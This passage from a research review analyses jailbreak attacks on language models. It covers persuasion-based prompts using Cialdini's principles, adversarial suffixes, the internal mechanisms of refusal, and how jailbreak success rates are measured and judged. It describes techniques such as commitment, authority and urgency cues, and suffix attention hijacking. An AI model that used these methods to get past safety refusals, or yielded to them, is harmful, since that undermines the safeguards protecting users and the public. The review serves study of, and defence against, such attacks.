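In the other half of the conversations, the request was for help making a regulated drug. Across both requests, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added more insults and more drugs, compliance rose less, by about 28 percentage points on average.

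This is better evidence for persuasion than the 2024 study offers, because the messages in each pair differed so little. In the authority test, only the name and description of the person who had vouched for the request changed. A model that ignored social standing would have complied about equally often with both messages.

All seven control messages made the same request without the persuasive cue, yet compliance ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%, a larger difference than most of the principles produced. In the social proof control, the user reported that only 8% of models had complied, which ought to discourage the model, but GPT-4o mini still gave the insult nine times out of ten. Perhaps mentioning a study helped. GPT-4o mini was highly sensitive to wording in general, not only to persuasion.

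The size of the effects also complicates the comparison with people. Meincke and colleagues note that their effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. A one-minute deadline raised the model's compliance from 13% to 85%, and a person who responded that strongly would be unusually easy to persuade.

The commitment result can be explained simply, without psychology. Once GPT-4o mini has called the user a bozo, the conversation contains an example of the model insulting the user on request, and the most natural continuation is another insult. A text predictor would follow that pattern even if it had learned nothing about people's desire to act consistently with what they have already done, which is the basis of Cialdini's principle.

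Another observation supports the idea that models have learned specifically human social patterns. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey of people who said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. One would expect this from a system trained on text in which people often follow other people's opinions and almost never follow those of AIs.

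Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they behave as if they were human in some respects. Their experiments support this description well if it means only that language which persuades people also changes what models do. The experiments give much less support to the idea that models respond for the same reasons as people, or to the same degree.

### Differences between models

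If models respond to persuasion, they may not all respond to the same kinds. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) tested this on six open models in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*. They had a helper model rewrite 520 harmful requests using each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, and counted a request as successful if any of its seven versions worked. The success rate rose from 1.5% to 27.7% on Llama-2 and from 19.4% to 71.7% on Vicuna. Across all six models, it rose by between 26 and 52 percentage points.

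Some of the rise may come from extra attempts, because each plain request got one try and each rewritten request got seven. Seven independent tries at the plain request could have raised the share Llama-2 answered to about 10% at most, Gemma's share from 2.1% to 14%, and Phi-4's from 0.8% to 5%. With rewording, all three reached between 27% and 31%, so the rewording must have helped. Vicuna, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 answered around a fifth of the plain requests, so repetition alone could in principle account for their entire increase.

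The ranking of the principles differed across models. Authority came first for Gemma and Phi-4 but last for Llama-3, while DeepSeek-R1 responded most to unity. Vicuna and Llama-2 had almost the same ranking, perhaps because Vicuna is built on a Llama model. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam call these rankings "persuasive fingerprints" and compare them to differences in personality. That comparison seems premature. Meincke and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they worded each principle and shouldn't be read as a ranking, and the same caution applies here.

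How well commitment works depends on the set-up. It was the most reliable principle in the experiments with GPT-4o mini, where the model had first granted a smaller request. In the fingerprint study, it ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on every model. The helper in that study had to fit the appeal into a single message, so the model had not yet agreed to anything. Zeng and colleagues list the same limitation for their own single-message experiments.

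The fingerprint study also casts doubt on whether persuasion is an especially powerful way to use a helper model. PAIR outperformed the prompts based on Cialdini's principles on five of the six models. On Llama-2, it succeeded on 68.5% of requests, compared with 27.7% for the Cialdini prompts. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite order, although the two studies gave the attacks different numbers of attempts. Logical appeal alone did better than the seven principles combined on four of the six models, which suggests that giving a reason may matter more than social pressure.

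Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling LLM's Copyright Infringement Risks under Adversarial Persuasive Prompting*, studied a different kind of refusal, the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. They asked models, mainly GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, for the first hundred words of *A Game of Thrones*, *The Hobbit* and the first Harry Potter novel, and used fourteen persuasion techniques to reword the requests. They measured how many of the words in each reply also appeared in the real opening.

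When the helper model had no further guidance, its persuasive rewordings often did no better than asking directly. They generally worked better when the helper had successful examples to imitate and a second model discarded versions that had drifted from the original request. A helper that concentrates on being persuasive may lose track of what it is supposed to ask for. Foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request, stood out among the techniques, most clearly for *The Hobbit*.

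Word overlap is a crude measure here because any two passages of English share many common words, so a moderate score doesn't show that the model copied a passage. High scores are more informative. They became more common as the researchers collected more replies, although the typical score hardly changed, so persistence seems to have helped mainly by producing an occasional close copy.

### Whether greater capability makes it worse

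The claim that stronger models are easier to persuade rests mainly on GPT-4 being more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. After three trials, the attack success rates were 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable, again by one request. Zeng and colleagues say that GPT-4 was more vulnerable after the first trial. That is a better comparison because neither model was close to the maximum, but it still covers only one pair of models and one set of requests.

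The Claude models are a bigger problem for the claim. Claude 2 could surely follow an argument in English better than Llama-2-7B could, yet PAP succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2. So understanding an argument isn't enough to make a model comply. The same is true of people, who can understand a sales pitch and still not buy anything.

Limiting the claim to susceptible families keeps it consistent with this result but weakens it. If a family's training can reduce the success rate to zero, training matters far more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Claude's resistance may come from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates the replies instead of a person, but they did not test this. PAIR and GCG also succeeded on no more than 4% of requests to either Claude model, so Claude's resistance was not specific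 to persuasion.

It also did not fully protect later versions. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes a 2026 test in which one appeal to unity raised compliance by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 6% to 66%. That model is more capable than Claude 2, but Anthropic's training and the test had also changed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

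By contrast, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that more capable target models were generally harder to jailbreak. Their evidence is much broader, covering more than 600 pairs of helper and target models and four attacks, including a version of PAP. Success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than the helper. The exceptions were four early Llama models, which were more robust than their capability predicted. Based on this pattern, GPT-4 should have resisted Zeng and colleagues' helper, which they had built on a weaker model, better than GPT-3.5 did.

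Panfilov and colleagues used the best result from the four attacks for each pair, so their trend doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. Capability may protect a model against some of these attacks and expose it to others. But their findings about the helpers suggest that social skill matters, because a helper's success was more closely related to its test scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than to its scores in science and mathematics.

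Meincke and colleagues also tried their prompts on GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini. Of the 49 comparisons, 22 could not show an effect because the model either always complied with the control message or never complied with either version. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, a much smaller effect than on the small model. The prompts may have suited GPT-4o mini better, but the result does not support the view that capability increases the danger.

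Some evidence supports a link between understanding and susceptibility. *IndicSafeEval* found that persuasion worked better in English and Hindi, which the models handled fluently, than in some other Indian languages. It attributes the lower success rates to poor command of the language rather than better safety training. But a model with a poor command of a language will also be worse at writing a harmful answer in it, so the low rates may be due more to poor answers than to failed persuasion.

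Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, avoided that difficulty by using a task with no harmful answer. They asked 14 models to mark incorrect solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 5, then added a persuasive sentence to each solution, such as a claim that an expert had checked the work or that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. The added sentence had no bearing on the mathematics, so a fair grader would give the same mark with or without it.

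All 14 models gave higher marks in at least some cases, but by no more than about 8%. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but larger models were not consistently safer. For example, the appeal to past judgments raised the marks given by the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 more than those given by the 14-billion-parameter version on all six sets of problems. On one set, the larger model's average mark rose from 3.51 to 3.69.

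The appeal to pity led the larger Qwen model to lower its marks on all six sets, while the smaller one raised them on five. In Hwang and colleagues' example of this appeal, an admission that the solution may have limitations comes before a description of the effort behind it. A careful reader would take the admission as a reason to look for mistakes, and the larger model may have responded more to it than to the emotion the sentence was meant to arouse.

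Zeng and colleagues considered only that better understanding lets a model follow an appeal, but it may also let the model recognise the appeal as a tactic. In the experiments for *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), newer models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when this happens.

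## Whether the two methods exploit one weakness or two

Experiments on the internal workings of models only partly support the idea that persuasion and suffixes work in different ways. The idea is plausible because a model must process what a message means to recognise flattery as a tactic, while a suffix of stray punctuation has no meaning to process.

On the one-weakness view, refusal depends on something narrow, such as the first few tokens of the reply or a single signal in the model's internal calculations. Anything that changes it enough gets the model to answer, whether it is an adversarial suffix or a persuasive rewording.

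On the two-weakness view, a suffix works because no developer anticipated it and it happens to make the model compute the wrong numbers. Persuasion instead exploits a judgement about context that a useful model has to make, such as whether to tell a customer with an allergy what is in the onion soup.

The two views lead to different expectations about how hard the weaknesses are to fix. Developers could in principle stop models from responding to gibberish without much affecting ordinary users, but a model that ignored people's reasons would be much less useful.

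### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues did propose two weaknesses in 2023, but these don't line up with the two methods.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls the first of two weaknesses competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack tested in the paper tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Training rewards models for following harmless instructions like that one, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a reply that begins this way.

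The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Their main example was a request written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Demanding that the reply start with a cheerful opening worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4. Demanding only "Hello!" worked on 6%, so the content of the opening mattered. Encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude, but only 3% on GPT-3.5, which mostly failed to understand them. This fits the idea that the attack relies on an ability that safety training did not cover. However, Wei and colleagues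 could not inspect the models or their training data, and they call their confirmation indirect.

Adversarial suffixes fit both explanations. Their gibberish is unlike the examples in safety training, which suggests mismatched generalisation. But the search also optimises for an affirmative opening that makes refusal unlikely to follow, as in the cheerful attack.

Persuasion is just as hard to classify. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a harmful request disguised as an educational question to illustrate competing objectives. But if Zeng and colleagues are right that safety research neglected persuasive language, persuasion also exploits a gap in what safety training covered.

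### Refusal in the first few tokens

For Qi and colleagues, the single weakness is that safety training acts mainly on the start of a reply. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token)

Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training. Training can make the answer very unlikely by cutting the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second at 0.8. The model will then look safe in ordinary tests, but an attack that gets it past the first token will usually get the rest of the answer.

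Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings that training could penalise.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 51.5% of the time before this training and 2.9% of the time afterwards. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

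The explanation therefore accounts for much of what suffixes do, but probably not all of it. If suffixes worked only by getting the model past its opening words, the extra training should have stopped them about as thoroughly as it stopped the supplied openings.

The main tests did not include persuasive prompts, though shallow refusal could easily explain them too. In ordinary writing, a flat "I cannot" seldom follows a polite, well-justified request, so a persuasive message should make that opening less likely. But this explains only where the refusal fails, and the two-weakness view is about how each attack makes it fail. A suffix search targets the opening words directly, while a persuasive message has to change them through its meaning.

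### A single direction for refusal

Another version of the one-weakness view concerns the model's internal state before it starts to reply. At each layer of its calculations, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Such a list defines a point in a space with as many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. To find the direction for refusal, researchers average the model's internal states h over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

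r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction.

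*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and a set of hand-written templates. All four shifted the models' internal states in roughly the direction opposite to r.

The researchers then took prompts that had succeeded and reset the refusal signal to its usual level for a harmful request:

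h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂ + c r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and c is the average signal for unaltered harmful requests. Suppose plain requests for the restaurant's secret recipe average 8 on this scale, ordinary talk about food averages 1, and a successful suffix brings the recipe request down to 2. The formula resets the signal to 8 and changes nothing else. Restoring the signal this way effectively disabled all four attacks.

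The success of this repair doesn't prove that the attacks exploit a single weakness. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might defeat almost any attack, whatever the attack had exploited. AutoDAN and the hand-written templates also barely worked on Llama-3, succeeding on 2.07% and 7.13% of requests, compared with 10.4% for the plain requests, so the evidence from that model comes mainly from GCG and PAIR.

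*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a similar result for a simple change of wording. In 13 cases, a model refused the original prompt but not a version that posed it as a question, even when an affirmation followed. Adding back the difference between the model's internal states for the original and the affirmed version restored the refusal in 12 cases. The same caution applies here, and the researchers also selected the 13 cases because the wording had changed the outcome.

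According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions, rather than a single one, can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model is unable to help. The directions differed, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, apparently because the different kinds of refusal share a core.

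Refusal may depend so heavily on one direction partly because of how developers train it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that more varied refusal openings in the training data can reduce this dependence. Llama-2 refuses with stock phrases, so it may support the one-weakness view more than most models do.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's internal signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal, which earlier work had often treated as one. They examined the model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that follow the request. Harmful requests tended to cluster together at the first point whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while at the second point requests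 clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Researchers tested whether the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal by adding a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the model should answer "No". Pushing its internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

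A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that saying "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by triggering the words a model uses to refuse, which would fit Qi and colleagues' account.

This separation lets researchers test whether persuasion works by making a request look harmless. If it does, the harmfulness signal should be weak when an attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and tried it on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. It flagged 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier. In most cases, the harmfulness signal was still present when the model complied.

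This counts against the simplest two-weakness account, in which persuasion disguises the request. A subtler two-weakness account is still possible, because people sometimes knowingly break a rule for what seems a good reason, and a model might reproduce that pattern. Disguise may also explain some of the 25% of prompts that the detector missed.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside the model become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, although they show up mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. So even after its first few tokens, a model may still contain the information it would need to stop.

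Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks can make a model comply through more than one internal mechanism. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction before the model writes anything, and that different classes of attack fall in separate regions when plotted along these two directions.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) used probes, small programs built to predict from a model's internal state whether a jailbreak will succeed. The researchers trained the probes on nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. If every attack changed the model in the same way, the probes should have done better. But a probe can also fail because it has learned the style of particular attacks, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that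 changes the internal state directly.

### How suffixes dominate attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* gives the most detailed account of what suffixes do. Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the marker tokens just before the reply. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Even when the researchers supplied an affirmative opening to the reply, the block stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

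They then measured how much of the information reaching the last marker token came from the suffix. Write a for the total output of attention at that token and a_suffix for the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (a_suffix · a) / ‖a‖²

The dominance scores of all the tokens in the input add up to 1. If the suffix scores 0.9, the rest of the input, including the harmful request, scores only 0.1 in total.

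GCG suffixes had, on average over the upper half of the model's layers, more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other additions tested, which included random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the suffix and almost none from the request. This could explain why suffixes weaken the internal signs of harm, since the state from which the model begins its reply contains little trace of the request.

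The researchers next compared 350 suffixes of varying universality. Suffixes with greater dominance tended to be more universal, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) in the layer where the link was strongest. The most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance. The correlation also held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance helps a suffix but does not guarantee success.

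To test whether this dominance helped cause the jailbreaks, the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the marker tokens, reducing each to a tenth of its strength. They used three models and sets of GCG prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general ability dropped by no more than about two percentage points. Much of the suffixes' effect therefore comes from a few strong links that the models largely don't need for ordinary requests, as we would expect if the two methods exploit different weaknesses.

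### What persuasion does inside the model

Persuasive messages may not depend on attention in the same way. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied wrappers, the text that a jailbreak places around a request. Harmful wrappers drew attention towards themselves equally whether the model complied or refused, so the overall share of attention does not explain why these attacks succeed. But switching off certain attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, did reduce compliance.

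*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studied persuasion, but on questions that had a correct answer and involved no refusal. The researchers ran a model on a persuasive prompt and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a run without the persuasion. Most replacements made almost no difference, but replacing the output of any of a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the model's support for the correct answer. In Llama 3, a single head in layer 17 had the largest effect.

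If persuasion overcomes refusals in the same way, it is less clear that suffixes exploit an accident of computation while persuasion exploits a judgement about context. A model may need to take account of reasons, but that doesn't mean it weighs them carefully. The response of a few attention heads to persuasive language could be as accidental as a suffix's effect on the marker tokens. Experiments on factual answers can't settle whether the same heads matter for refusals.

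In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 35,000 attempts on seven models to try to identify which of 37 prompt features cause jailbreaks. They studied the wording of templates but not how that wording affects the models internally.

### An experiment that could separate the views

Researchers could test whether the two methods exploit one weakness or two by making a single internal repair to a model, then giving it adversarial suffixes, persuasive adversarial prompts and harmless requests supported by good reasons. If the repair stopped both attacks and the model still answered the harmless requests, that would be evidence for one weakness. If it stopped the suffixes but not persuasion, or stopped persuasion only by making the model ignore good reasons too, that would be evidence for two.

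Yu and colleagues carried out part of this experiment by training models to refuse harmful requests even with the refusal direction removed, so that refusal would no longer depend on that direction alone. On Gemma-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6% and PAIR's from 38.4% to 8.75%. The model still answered about 89% of a set of harmless requests that looked risky, almost the same share as before.

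One repair greatly weakened both a suffix attack and a rewording attack. This is better evidence for a common weakness than the results of forcing the refusal signal back up. However, PAIR's helper can use any rewording that works, and Yu and colleagues did not test prompts built on named persuasion techniques. They also did not design their harmless requests to include the kind of honest reasons that a persuasive prompt imitates.

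Their comparison with R2D2, a method that trains a model against GCG attacks, gives mixed results. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 22.7% of the time after R2D2 and 57.5% after ordinary refusal training. The difference for PAIR was much smaller, 39.5% versus 43.4%, as one would expect if suffixes and rewording exploited separate weaknesses. On Llama-3-8B, though, R2D2 protected more against PAIR than against GCG.

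*HARC* proposes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions. Its success would not show that there had been only one weakness, because a single training method can repair two at once.

The evidence suggests that both methods ultimately work by weakening the model's tendency to refuse, which in current open models is narrow enough for very different inputs to overcome. Weaker evidence suggests that they do this in different ways, since most of the internal experiments used suffixes or general rewording. A good next test would be to weaken the strongest attention links when the model is given persuasive prompts. The two-weakness view predicts that these prompts would remain much more effective than suffixes did.

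## How success is counted

Zeng and colleagues reported that persuasive prompts jailbroke Llama-2-7B on 92% of requests. A month later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported 2.7% for the same kind of attack on the same model. Later studies of Llama-2 found rates in between, with 42% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) and 22% in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

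These figures could all be correct, because the four teams drew requests from three different sets, did not all use the same helper model, and counted success differently.

| Study | Prompts per request | Judge | Rate is a share of | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 400 | GPT-4, highest harm rating only | Requests | 92% |
| Luo and Han | 80 | HarmBench's classifier | Requests | 42% |
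| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | Qwen3 with a rubric | Requests | 22% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 5 | HarmBench's classifier | Prompts | 2.7% |

### How many attempts

Each of Zeng and colleagues' trials could run through all 40 persuasion techniques, so success within ten trials allows up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

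P = 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰

Since 1 − 0.9937⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92, a rate of 92% would need only about 0.6% of prompts to work.

Neither assumption holds exactly. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests within three trials, or 120 prompts, which implies that about 1.8% of prompts worked. At that rate, ten trials should have succeeded on all 50 requests, but they succeeded on only 46. A few requests were evidently much harder than the rest. Some techniques also work better than others, so 0.6% is only a rough estimate.

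How success is counted helps to explain the gap between 92% and 2.7%. Mazeika and colleagues counted each prompt separately, and on the 200 requests most like those of Zeng and colleagues, persuasion worked on Llama-2 0.7% of the time. The two studies may have found much the same weakness. The close match is partly luck, though, because the studies used different judges and Mazeika and colleagues had to use a different helper model, since the original was unpublished.

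An average over attempts also doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. Suppose the restaurant assistant guards ten recipes and a tester asks for each one ten times. If it gives away only the onion soup recipe, but does so every time, it fails on 10% of attempts and 10% of requests. If it gives away each recipe once, it still fails on 10% of attempts, but on 100% of requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that mixed the two ways of counting. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which only varies the settings for picking tokens, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B, against 31% for GCG. But they sampled 392 replies to each request with their method and only one with GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

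A fairer test gives the plain request as many attempts as the attack. Luo and Han did this with 80 queries per request. Persuasive prompts had a higher success rate than repetition on Llama-2 (42% to 9%) and GPT-4o (41% to 11%), but a lower one on GPT-3.5 (59% to 67%) and Vicuna (70% to 98%). A high success rate on GPT-3.5 after hundreds of prompts is therefore weak evidence that persuasion caused it.

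Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two other attacks on Vicuna, one that repeatedly rephrases the request and one that wraps it in nested fiction. Rephrasing had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it got up to 25 replies per request and nested fiction got one. When each got up to five, nested fiction had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. Rephrasing also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

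### Which requests

Some test sets include harmless questions, so a model that answers them is wrongly counted as jailbroken. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In the original comparison, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak.

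Repeated requests can also distort success rates. AdvBench, the collection published with GCG, has 520 requests, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that suits that subject is counted as a success 24 times. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by using a subset of 50 requests with the duplicates removed.

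### Looking for refusal phrases

The simplest method is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". A reply that contains none of them counts as a success, whether or not it answers the request.

Nguyen and colleagues show that phrase matching can greatly overstate an attack's success. One attack they tested translates each request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% when a model graded the replies with a rubric. When they read 50 replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

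Phrase matching can miss even plain refusals. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven small open models with a rule-based judge whose list of refusal phrases used only straight apostrophes. Two of the Llama models often used curly ones, so the judge missed some of their refusals. At least 80 of the 472 responses it counted as successes were refusals.

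By this count, jailbreaks succeeded 40.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% on its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. Removing the 49 known apostrophe errors lowers Llama-3.1's rate to about 21%. A second judge, a model that assessed the content of the replies, gave almost equal rates of 18.4% for Llama-3.1 and 17.2% for Llama-3. The uncorrected count alone could have suggested that Meta's safety training had got worse.

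The study is small and provisional. Each model answered 250 prompts once, and the second judge saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. That judge was Phi-4, itself one of the seven models under test, and Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. These limitations don't affect the apostrophe error, which other researchers could easily make too.

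### What HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardised

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. Changing the length of the replies could move a success rate based on phrase matching by up to 30%. HarmBench, released in February 2024, fixed the length at 512 tokens and had every target model pick its most likely token at each step. It also supplied 510 harmful behaviours, written criteria for success and a classifier trained to apply them. Under its rules, researchers may not tune an attack on the behaviours or the classifier reserved for the final test.

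The classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for phrase matching.

StrongREJECT, released the same month by Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests that leading models refused and that have checkable answers. Its judge is a language model with a rubric. The model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

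score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the restaurant assistant praises the onion soup at length but names no ingredients. The reply might get 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.25. Phrase matching would record a complete success.

To test the StrongREJECT rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average. The rubric and the HarmBench classifier each scored them about 0.01 higher.

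HarmBench and StrongREJECT define success differently. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the result is wrong, such as code that doesn't run, because it is meant to measure a model's safety training separately from its ability. StrongREJECT gives useless answers lower scores, partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. HarmBench's definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model still refuses under attack, while StrongREJECT's suits someone estimating how much an attacker would gain.

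### How far to trust a judge

A judge can flag harmless replies or miss harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that are flagged. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 replies that people had labelled. HarmBench's classifier had a recall of 97% but a precision of 84%, so 16% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models, given a short rubric, had recalls between 6% and 65%.

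These errors greatly change the reported success rate. People labelled about 45% of the replies harmful. By Gao's figures, the rate would have been 53% using HarmBench's classifier and 3% using the weakest of the small models. Gao did not tune the rubric, so a better one might have reduced the errors.

A judge's errors matter most when their rates differ between the models or attacks being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful replies half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

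They also suspect that gibberish suffixes cause more false alarms than other attacks, because the suffixes may lead a model to ramble. If so, a comparison of suffixes with persuasion could depend on the judge, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues scored both attacks on three open models with three judges. The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests to each model) that each judge counted as successes.

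| Judge | Persuasive prompts | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT rubric | 52.7% | 26.7% |

Persuasive prompts succeed twice as often as GCG under the rubric, but only a third as often under the other judge. The rubric result seems more relevant because the rubric measures whether the reply answers the request. But it doesn't settle which attack is stronger, because Qwen3, which applied the rubric, also wrote the persuasive prompts, and those prompts got five attempts to GCG's one.

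Using several judges may reduce errors. Franco used a panel of five for the 2026 tests of Anthropic's models. If five judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99% of the time. But real judges tend to fail on the same replies. Mazeika and colleagues trained two classifiers that made 41 and 51 errors on about 600 replies. They shared 26 of those errors, whereas independent classifiers would have shared three or four. The two classifiers learned from related data, so a panel of less similar judges should do better.

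Researchers check all other scoring methods against human readers, but human reading is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 replies. People also disagree, especially about partial answers, so HarmBench gives its annotators rules. For example, a full answer with a warning attached counts as a success, but a vague or very short answer doesn't.

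### Newer judges

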